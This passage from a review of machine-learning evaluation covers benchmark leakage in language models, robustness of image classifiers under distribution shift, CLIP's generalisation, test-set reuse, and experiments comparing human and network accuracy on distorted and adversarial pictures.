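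To look for leakage, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But the Llemma models, which had a few GSM8K problems in their training data, assigned the text a high probability and had almost no gap. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. It may have learned GSM8K's style of solution in training without learning the test questions. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) likewise separates leaked questions from excessive training on similar tasks.

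*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* offers more direct evidence for four base models, which are language models trained to continue text but not trained further as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full with its reference answer, and neither was in the input. The text had to match exactly, apart from capital letters and spacing.

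| Base model | GSM8K leaked | DROP leaked | Average score on 20 tests | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 3.3% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 5.1% | 2.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1% | 1.9% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

DROP is a reading-comprehension test, and little of it leaked in any of the four models. ERNIE-5.5-Flash recited most of GSM8K, and its average fell from the highest to the lowest when the researchers gave no credit for recited questions. A model that can write out a test in order, including a typing error in one of the solutions, has almost certainly trained on it. But a model may also have learned from a question it can't repeat word for word.

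The adjusted scores exaggerate how much the leak helped, since they count every recited question as wrong, even if the model could have solved it unaided. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but with 80.1% of the questions counted as wrong, it could have scored at most 19.9%. It therefore solved about 86% of the problems it did not recite and 92% of those it did. If the problems it did not recite were equally hard and new to the model, the leak added only about five points to its score. They may not have been new, so only a test with unseen problems, like GSM1k, could show how much the model gained.

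In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on nine of the ten public tests in HELM-lite, a suite for comparing language models. The networks learned little except those tests. One with 69 million parameters scored 98.0% on GSM8K, above the 95.6% of the leaderboard's best model, but zero on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions left out of its training. The eight-point drop on GSM1k is small by comparison, which suggests that most of the accuracy of the models tested on it was real.

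A new test also stays unseen only until it is published. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025, and any model trained after publication could have seen the problems.

### Irrelevant text and current models

Irrelevant sentences continued to cause errors after SQuAD models went out of use. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which such sentences substantially lowered language models' accuracy on school mathematics. In the newest tests, some models can ignore a lot of irrelevant material, but others still can't.

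*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gives open-weight models a logic problem with a chain of four deductions and up to 128 irrelevant rules. Most models remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and several, including Qwen3.5-9B, still answered correctly every time with 128. DeepSeek-R1-14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules. Neither size nor training for step-by-step reasoning reliably predicted which models would stay accurate.

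*QMFOL* (2026) uses harder logic problems and up to 20 irrelevant rules. Average accuracy fell as more of these rules were added, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were among the models that lost least. In a test of whether the extra length alone caused the drop, Qwen3-32B, the least robust model, scored 75.7%, close to its 76.7% with no irrelevant rules, so the content of the rules seems to be what lowers accuracy.

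*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tests something closer to reading comprehension. It hides the passage containing the answer among others that range from a repeated sentence about green grass to text closely related to the question. Across models and four question-answering datasets, performance did not fall in proportion to the share of difficult passages.

AddSent adds one sentence built to resemble the question. None of these tests does that, so their results can't be compared directly with the 36.4 F1 of 2017. Running AddSent on current models would allow a direct comparison, but SQuAD and the original misleading sentences have been public for years, so a high score might only show that the models had been trained on them. A fair test would need new passages and new fake answers.

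## What comparisons across many models show

Developers who train a network to handle noise and blur usually hope that it will also do better on new photographs. Finding out whether these gains tend to go together requires comparing many networks. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, using about a billion predictions.

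These comparisons used networks that other people had already trained, so any two may differ in design, training data and training time at once. If networks with more training data do better on new photographs, the data may be the cause, but teams with large datasets may also have used better training methods. Comparing existing models therefore shows only which properties occur together. Finding the cause requires training networks that differ in only one respect.

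### Why the scores lie on a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why accuracy on the new test set follows accuracy on the old one so closely. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, and each classifier has a skill $s$ and gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. That probability is 50% when difficulty equals skill and 84% when difficulty is one unit below skill.

Suppose the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expression $\Phi(s-\tau)$ is the probability that a standard normal number $Z$ is below $s-\tau$, or equivalently that $Z+\tau$ is below $s$. The sum $Z+\tau$ is also normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$, so the classifier's accuracy on the whole set is

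$$a=\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to an accuracy puts it on what statisticians call the probit scale, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If $a_1$ is the accuracy on the old set and $a_2$ the accuracy on the new one, eliminating $s$ from the two equations gives a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_2)=u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_1)+v,\qquad u=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}},\qquad v=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

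Two classifiers are enough to draw such a line. On the probit scale, AlexNet's accuracies of 56.5% and 44.0% become 0.164 and −0.151, and PNASNet's 82.9% and 72.2% become 0.950 and 0.589. The line through these two points has $u=0.94$ and $v=-0.305$. The table compares this line's predictions for other models with those of the line Recht and colleagues fitted to plain percentages.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy, probit line | New accuracy, percentage line | New accuracy, measured |
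|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 25.3% | 18.8% | 24.1% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 62.0% | 62.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 64.2% | 64.3% | 63.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 67.0% |

The two lines agree for the networks, but the probit line is far closer to the much weaker Fisher-vector model. If the old images' difficulties had a standard deviation of 1, the probit line would mean that the new images were 0.46 units harder on average, with a standard deviation of 1.12. Recht and colleagues stress that this model of difficulty illustrates how a line could arise and isn't the true explanation. Other curves would also work in place of $\Phi$.

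The choice of scale also affects the argument about overfitting. PNASNet's lead over AlexNet is larger on the new images than on the original ones in percentage points, but slightly smaller on the probit scale. The slope above 1 was therefore weak evidence that later models had extended their lead, even before Engstrom and colleagues corrected the slope.

### Effective robustness

Accurate models tend to do better on every test, so a high score on shifted data may show only that a model is good in general. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the shifted data, but the first lost far less. To separate robustness from accuracy, they fit a line to models trained in the standard way and measure how far another model lies above it:

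$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is ordinary accuracy, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta$ is the line's prediction. They call $\rho$ effective robustness and fit the line on the logit scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has nearly the same shape as the probit scale. ResNet-152 has an effective robustness of 0.3 points relative to the line through AlexNet and PNASNet. A network with the same ordinary accuracy but 72% accuracy on the new images would have an effective robustness of 5.3 points.

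Making a model worse can raise its effective robustness. If half of ResNet-50's answers, chosen at random, were replaced with guesses, its accuracy would fall by about half, to 38.1% on the old images and 31.7% on the new ones. The line predicts 27.8% on the new images for a model with that accuracy on the old ones, so the modified model would have an effective robustness of about 4 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the modified model's accuracy on the shifted test minus the original model's, and a useful change should raise both measures.

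### From synthetic damage to new photographs

The models Taori and colleagues tested included 78 standard ones, 86 designed or trained to be robust, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet provides. The synthetic tests used style transfer, adversarial attacks and 38 kinds of corruption. The natural tests used unaltered pictures from sources such as ImageNet-V2, videos, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and against varied backgrounds.

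Effective robustness to corruptions was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Across the non-standard models, the correlation between the two was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. These correlations are low partly because hardly any model had much effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, and with 10,000 images the sampling error is about as large as most of the differences between models. The more direct evidence is that methods with large gains on corruptions left accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost where the line predicted.

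Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, predicted performance on new photographs better than average robustness across corruptions did. But models trained on these corruptions had no substantial effective robustness on those photographs, so developers could not use the correlation to improve their models.

The main exceptions were models trained on more data, though their gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million images collected by Google, lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the line. A ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection was slightly below the line, so more data did not always produce a gain.

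Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet's images and on as few as 125 of its classes. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy but left the networks on the same line. More images of the same kind therefore seem to make a classifier more accurate without making it more robust in this sense, at least up to the size of ImageNet.

Results differ on other natural tests. When a model had to classify the worst of 20 neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on another. Their lower starting accuracy cancelled the benefit, so the adversarially trained ResNet-50s still did worse than ordinary ones. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points.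 One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Training on synthetic changes can help with pictures that look very different from photographs, even if it doesn't help on ImageNet-V2.

### Where the line holds and where it fails

For *Accuracy on the Line*, researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, and compared their accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. The $R^2$ values below give the share of the variation explained by a straight line on the probit scale.

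| Training data | Shifted test | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos from some camera traps | Photos from other camera traps | 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet, 0.536 for others |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

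Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. The pattern failed most badly on Camelyon17, a set of breast-tissue images used to test tumour detection. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The first score was therefore almost useless for predicting the second, and averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the scatter.

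A simple Gaussian problem shows how a shift can preserve the line or break it. Each example is a vector $x$ with label $y=\pm1$, mean $y\mu$ and noise $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ is right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|))$. Suppose the shift multiplies the signal by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and also moves the mean by $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$ of length 1. Then

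$$\Phi^{-1}(a_2)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_1)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

In $d$ dimensions, the final fraction is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so when $d$ is large only the line is left. If the signal shrinks to 0.7 of its strength and the noise stays the same, accuracy falls from 95% to about 87.5%, or from 80% to about 72%, whatever the classifier's weights.

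The argument fails if $\Delta$ isn't independent of the classifier. An attacker who knows $\theta$ can choose the most harmful direction, and two models with equal ordinary accuracy may then differ greatly in accuracy under attack. Extra training data may contain information about $\Delta$, which can lift a model above the line. The noise also has to preserve the images' pattern of variation. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, and Gaussian noise equally strong in all directions changes that pattern. When the researchers gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

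ImageNet-trained networks with no training on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy between CIFAR-10 and its second replication, CIFAR-10.2, than the usual line predicts, but they still lost some. This suggests that accuracy drops on the replicated images partly because networks trained on CIFAR-10 are slightly biased towards its mix of pictures, and partly because the new pictures are somewhat harder for networks in general.

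Models with higher ordinary accuracy sometimes do worse on shifted data, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They point out that researchers can miss this pattern if they keep only the models with the best ordinary scores, because they discard the models that would reveal it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified one cause. When training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features, a model can use those features to fit the noise. This may do little harm on ordinary test data but cause many errors once the features change.

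### CLIP above the line

CLIP, the network trained on 400 million web pictures and their captions, was the first to score well above the line on several natural tests. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match. It can do this without training on ImageNet. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that CLIP models lose about 6 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models.

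A smaller drop isn't enough to show effective robustness, but one CLIP model also scores higher on ImageNet-V2 than its accuracy on the original ImageNet images predicts. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists the model at 63.4% on the original images and 56.0% on ImageNet-V2. The line through AlexNet and PNASNet predicts 50.7% on ImageNet-V2, so the model's effective robustness is about 5 points, more than twice the 2.1 points of the ResNet-152 in Taori and colleagues' comparison.

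CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in many ways, so Fang and colleagues separately tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the captions used in training, the sentences used at test time, and the loss function. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They then trained one network on these pictures and captions using CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both networks had roughly the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's. Giving the first network CLIP's trained language component raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

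They next tried to get the robustness without the language. They took 15 million Flickr pictures on which CLIP-style training produces effective robustness, and first trained a network on the pictures alone. For the final stage, they used the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained exactly one class name, which a program assigned as the label.

| Training on the Flickr pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted tests |
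|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then simple class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The network without a language model did almost as well on both measures. Varying the sentences used at test time in more than a hundred ways changed effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Networks trained on ImageNet with loss functions similar to CLIP's stayed close to the ordinary line. For the effect of the number of images, Fang and colleagues rely on the earlier finding that cutting a training set at random moves a model along the line, but that finding is weaker evidence about collections of hundreds of millions. They conclude that the mix of training pictures is the main cause. Captions matter indirectly, because they let a developer use varied pictures that nobody has sorted into classes.

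### Controlling for overlap with the test

A varied collection might make a network more general, or it might just include pictures like those in the test. To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues first removed every web picture that resembled a test picture more closely than any ImageNet training picture did, then retrained CLIP. For ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, this removed 8.3 million of 201 million training pictures. Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while the line for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14%. For ImageNet-V2, removing close matches did not change accuracy.

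But many drawings of other things remained in the training set, so CLIP could still have learned what drawings look like. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. The researchers labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings. They then trained CLIP on three collections of 57 million pictures each.

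| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random web pictures | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Nearly half of CLIP's accuracy on renditions therefore depended on having seen renditions in training. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 to 57 million pictures, so it would probably persist in larger ones. The paper's claim that web-scale training creates only an illusion of generalisation is fair for drawings and paintings but too strong for photographs. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them), CLIP trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on the whole web mix.

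That result doesn't fully separate variety from overlap, since 57 million web photographs probably include many odd angles and cluttered rooms. No rule for identifying the unusual pictures in ObjectNet is as clear as the distinction between drawings and photographs, which a program can sort. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes a finer control for style, in which CLIP is trained on some classes in the test's style and then tested on different classes in that style. LAION-C, the test of unfamiliar distortions by Li and colleagues, needs no retraining and was hard even for multimodal systems of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini, but it can't show how much of CLIP's gain on ordinary photographs comes from overlap.

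### Test sets that people reuse for years

Comparisons across many models can also measure adaptive overfitting, if researchers can find unused data from the original source. Kaggle competitions routinely provide such data. Competitors see their score on one part of the test data after each submission, while a hidden part decides the final ranking. When the organisers split the data at random, both parts come from the same distribution, so a consistent drop on the hidden part suggests overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores across more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This result may not apply to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because researchers have tuned models on them for many years, while a Kaggle competition usually lasts only a few months.

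MNIST allows a test over a longer period, because researchers had reused its public test digits for more than twenty years. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. In *Cold Case: The Lost MNIST Digits* (2019), Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou traced the released digits back to a government archive of handwriting and worked out how to reproduce the other 50,000. Error rates were slightly higher on the recovered digits than on the public ones, but the ranking of classifiers stayed broadly reliable. This looks like mild overfitting that hardly affects which model a researcher would choose.

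One possible reason, which Recht and colleagues had suggested, is that the models are similar to one another. Horia Mania and colleagues tested this idea in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). They found that ImageNet models agree with one another much more often than their accuracies alone would imply, and proved that such agreement limits overfitting.

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 models, each with a true accuracy of 75%, on 10,000 images and keeps the one with the highest score. If the models' errors are unrelated, one of any two models will be right and the other wrong on 37.5% of the images, and the winner's score will be about 1.4 points too high. If two models differ in this way on only 10% of the images, the winner's score will be about 0.7 points too high. Both figures are far below the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2. Real tuning can inflate scores more than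 this, because researchers build each new model on what worked for the last one.

Shared errors may also help explain why so many models lie on one line. According to *Accuracy on the Line*, Mania and Suvrit Sra showed that models lie approximately on a line if certain patterns of shared and separate errors are about as common on the new data as on the old.

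## People tested on the same material

Comparing models shows which ones lose less accuracy on new or damaged pictures, and testing people on the same pictures helps to show how much loss is reasonable. If people also make more mistakes on the new pictures, the pictures are probably harder or have worse labels. If only the models do, a weakness in the models is more likely. For example, people scored 3.0 F1 points lower on Amazon reviews than on SQuAD, while the models scored 17.4 points lower.

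A human score depends heavily on how researchers obtained it. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) describes the human error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet as a widely used reference. This figure is the top-5 error of one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 with no time limit. Someone without practice may not know that ImageNet separates over a hundred dog breeds, and it is harder to classify a picture seen for a fifth of a second than one studied for a minute. Human participants may also have an advantage on ambiguous pictures, because people wrote the labels.

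### The hardest CIFAR-10 images

Recht and colleagues gave nine graduate students the images that the fewest models had classified correctly, about 5% of each CIFAR-10 test set (500 original images and 115 new ones). The images came in random order, so the students didn't know which set each one came from. On average they got 77.2% of the original images right and 78.0% of the new ones. Four students did better on the original images and five on the new.

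This is weak evidence about the eight points that typical networks lost. With only 115 new images, each student's score on them is uncertain by about eight points either way. The test also left out most of the images that account for the drop. One VGG network missed 7.0% of the old test set and 15.1% of the new one. The students saw only the 115 hardest new images, which make up 5.75% of the new set. Even if the network missed all of those, its errors on images the students never saw make up over 9% of the set.

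### Five people and a thousand classes

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a far more thorough test on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of the researchers, known as A to E, labelled the images themselves because few other people would agree to learn 1,000 classes.

A, B and C first marked as right or wrong each of the 182,597 different answers that 72 networks had given on 40,683 images. Multi-label accuracy, the measure in the table below, counts any answer they marked as right as correct.

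The three then stayed away from the images for six months before training together with D and E, who had never seen them. They practised on other ImageNet images, with special exercises for dogs, monkeys and insects, and wrote a guide with entries for 431 classes. In the test, each person labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in mixed order and could consult the guide and 100 example pictures per class. The median time was 26 seconds per image and 36 hours for the whole task. Afterwards the team reviewed the human answers too, mixed with answers from networks to reduce bias.

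| Who answered | Old images | ImageNet-V2 | Drop in points | Old images, objects only | ImageNet-V2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.2% | 96.5% | 0.7 | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 | 82.5% | 72.8% |
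| AdvProp, trained partly on adversarial examples | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 | 95.0% | 89.1% |

The people's accuracy fell by about half a point on average, while the three networks' accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points. A high starting score can hide a change in difficulty, because even a large proportional rise in a small number of errors lowers accuracy only slightly. However, FixRes started about as high as the people did, and its error rate rose from 4.5% to 10.4%, while the people's average rose from 4.9% to 5.4%. With 1,000 images in each sample, one person's drop is uncertain by about two points either way, so people may have found the new images slightly harder, but it is very unlikely that they found them as hard as the networks did.

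This seems to conflict with the finding that annotators selected the ImageNet-V2 images less often than the old ones. Both results could be true if the new images mostly need a closer look, which a trained person with a guide can take. To check how much such images matter, we can look only at the images that the five people labelled in a median time of a minute or less, 756 old and 714 new. Even on these quickly labelled images, FixRes's accuracy fell from 96.2% on the old ones to 92.3% on the new ones, and ResNet-50's fell from 86.8% to 79.6%. These drops are smaller than those on the full set of images, so difficulty probably explains part of the loss.

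The people and the networks also made different mistakes. All five people missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks missed the same 27 images, and 19 of those showed objects, such as a cup and a nail. Only two images, both with dogs, were in both groups.

The five people tested were researchers who also wrote the answer key, so they are not a neutral sample. A, B and C could have remembered some of the images, but D and E had not seen them before and had equally small drops, so memory is unlikely to be the reason. Shankar and colleagues argue that the people's results prove that a classifier can be equally accurate on both test sets. The results do show this for trained people with plenty of time, but the experiment did not test whether untrained people would be as consistent across the two sets.

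### Noise, blur and brief glimpses

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) tested people and networks on damaged pictures and tried to make the task equally fair to both. They replaced the 1,000 classes with 16 everyday ones, such as dog, boat and bottle. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a patch of noise to limit further processing in the brain, because the networks process each picture only once. People then had 1.5 seconds to click on a class.

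In the noise experiment, five people each judged 1,280 pictures. The program added a random number to every pixel, up to a set limit in either direction. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels.

| Who answered | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise of up to 0.1 | Noise at which accuracy was about 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 |
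| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 |

VGG-16 was the most accurate on clean pictures, but its accuracy fell 46 points under noise that lowered people's accuracy by five. People could tolerate three and a half times as much noise as VGG-16 before their accuracy fell to the same level. When the noise reached 0.35, AlexNet labelled 92% of the pictures "bottle", whatever they showed, while people still spread their answers over all 16 classes. VGG-16 handled low contrast, however, about as well as people did. Removing the colour lowered people's accuracy by about two points and the networks' by about five on average, with AlexNet losing more than seven.

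Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, gave people more time and a harder task. Fifteen people recruited online sorted clean, noisy and blurred pictures into ten dog breeds and could look at example pictures throughout. They got 92.9% of clean pictures right, excluding one participant who scored 8%. On noisy and blurred pictures they beat three networks, including versions fine-tuned on the same kind of damage, and the people's mistakes correlated little with the networks' mistakes.

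The procedure may have exaggerated the people's lead. People first saw each picture at the strongest of five levels of damage. If they answered correctly, they got credit for all the milder levels too. If not, they tried again later at the next level down. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would therefore get credit for $1-0.9^5$, or 41%, of the pictures at the mildest level. A classifier that called every picture a dalmatian would get credit for only 10%. At strong damage, the networks without fine-tuning put most pictures into one or two breeds, so they gained less from repeated tries than a person who varied their guesses would.

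In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) extended the brief-glimpse test to twelve kinds of distortion and collected 82,880 answers. People did better than ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet on all but the two colour changes, where the scores were similar. Their lead was small for low contrast and large for noise, blur and rotation.

They also trained networks from scratch on damaged pictures, using far more training data than Dodge and Karam's 250 images. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on, but the advantage didn't carry over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person. Networks trained on every distortion except one type of noise got 11% to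 14% accuracy on the missing type, compared with 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that type. The better transfer between noise types described earlier came from a test with milder damage, in which even an ordinary network kept 79% of its accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise.

People may do better than the networks on fog and snow partly because they have seen both all their lives. Familiarity is a poor explanation for their advantage on eidolon distortions, which artificially scramble pictures in a way meant to resemble what people see at the edge of their vision. At one medium strength in the 2017 experiments, people got 75.3% of these pictures right and the networks averaged 38.3%.

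### How far newer models caught up

These comparisons used networks from 2015 or earlier. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Robert Geirhos and colleagues repeated them with newer networks on 17 sets of distorted or redrawn pictures. The best networks, which had trained on much larger collections of pictures, beat people on most of the sets. The people again saw each picture only briefly, so the result doesn't show how well they would do against the networks with more time.

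Equal accuracy still leaves room for very different mistakes. To measure this, researchers count how often a person and a network are both right or both wrong on the same picture, then subtract the agreement expected by chance. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the observed agreement is $c$, error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{c-c_{\text{chance}}}{1-c_{\text{chance}}},\qquad c_{\text{chance}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

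Two observers who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 84% instead, $\kappa$ is 0.5. In the 2021 experiments, people's errors matched other people's errors better than networks' errors did, even where the networks were more accurate. Training on more pictures often reduced this difference but didn't remove it.

In 2025, Li and colleagues found a similar change in accuracy on LAION-C, which uses six deliberately strange distortions. In their laboratory test, the best models matched or beat the best human participants. People also struggle with a picture rebuilt from tiny tiles, so a model's low score on such pictures may reflect the missing information more than a weakness in the model. The large human lead on ordinary noise and blur in 2017 was specific to the networks of that time.

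### Adversarial pictures shown to people

Researchers can't compute the gradient of a person's answer, so they can't search for the smallest change that fools that person. They can only make changes that fool networks and test whether those changes also fool people.

Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested people on adversarial images in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They altered pictures by up to 32 grey levels to fool several networks at once, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more errors on the altered pictures than on pictures with the same pattern added upside down, so the pattern had more effect than ordinary noise. The 32-level limit was four times the 8 levels common on CIFAR-10, and the effect was much weaker on people than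 on the networks.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture side by side, such as a vase altered slightly towards "cat" and the same vase altered towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. People picked the "cat" version more than half the time, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 grey levels.

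A forced choice can reveal an influence too weak to change what someone sees. Suppose people pick the "cat" version 55% of the time. If the alteration determines a share $s$ of the choices and the rest are coin flips, the rate is $0.5+s/2$, so $s$ is 10% and the alteration made no difference to the other 90%. All of these people would still call the object a vase if asked to name it. A fooled network gives the wrong name, often with high confidence, and the undefended CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench does so on practically every attacked picture. The human results therefore support theIDea that the alterations contain faint traces of the target class, as the research on fragile features suggests, more than the idea that people share the networks' weakness.

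### Pictures that split robust classifiers

Adversarial training makes a network's answers less likely to change when ordinary photographs are slightly altered. Reznik and colleagues tested whether it also makes the network classify pictures as people do. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks (ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L) and made pictures that two of them classified differently, each with high confidence.

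An image generator called BigGAN produced the pictures from a list of numbers, and a search program adjusted the numbers. For a first network $f$ with target class $A$ and a second network $g$ with target class $B$, the program minimised

$$-\log f(A\mid x)-\log g(B\mid x)$$

If the first network gives "lion" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives "race car" 0.8, the value is 0.33. If the second gives "race car" only 0.1, the value rises to 2.41, so the value is low only when both probabilities are high. The search used no gradients, so hiding them would not have stopped it.

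There were 1,008 pictures, three for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes. Sixty people recruited online judged 168 pictures each, so every picture got ten judgements. With no time limit, they chose between the two networks' answers and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Prediction of a person's choice | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on pictures made to split it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
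| The same four, on pictures made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all pictures | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| Majority of the other nine people | about 86% |

The first row is less dramatic than it looks, because the two networks always gave opposite answers. Whenever a person agreed with one, they disagreed with the other, so the average over the four networks had to be 50%. One network could still have matched people's choices much more often than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who saw the pictures as one of the networks did, that network predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices. With real people, no network came close to that, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

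The 17 other networks are better evidence of a general difference, because the search didn't target them. On average, one of these networks agreed with a person on 67.3% of the pictures, while two people agreed on 81.3%. Networks with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people noticeably more. These percentages don't apply to ordinary photographs, because the search selected pictures that robust networks classify differently from one another.

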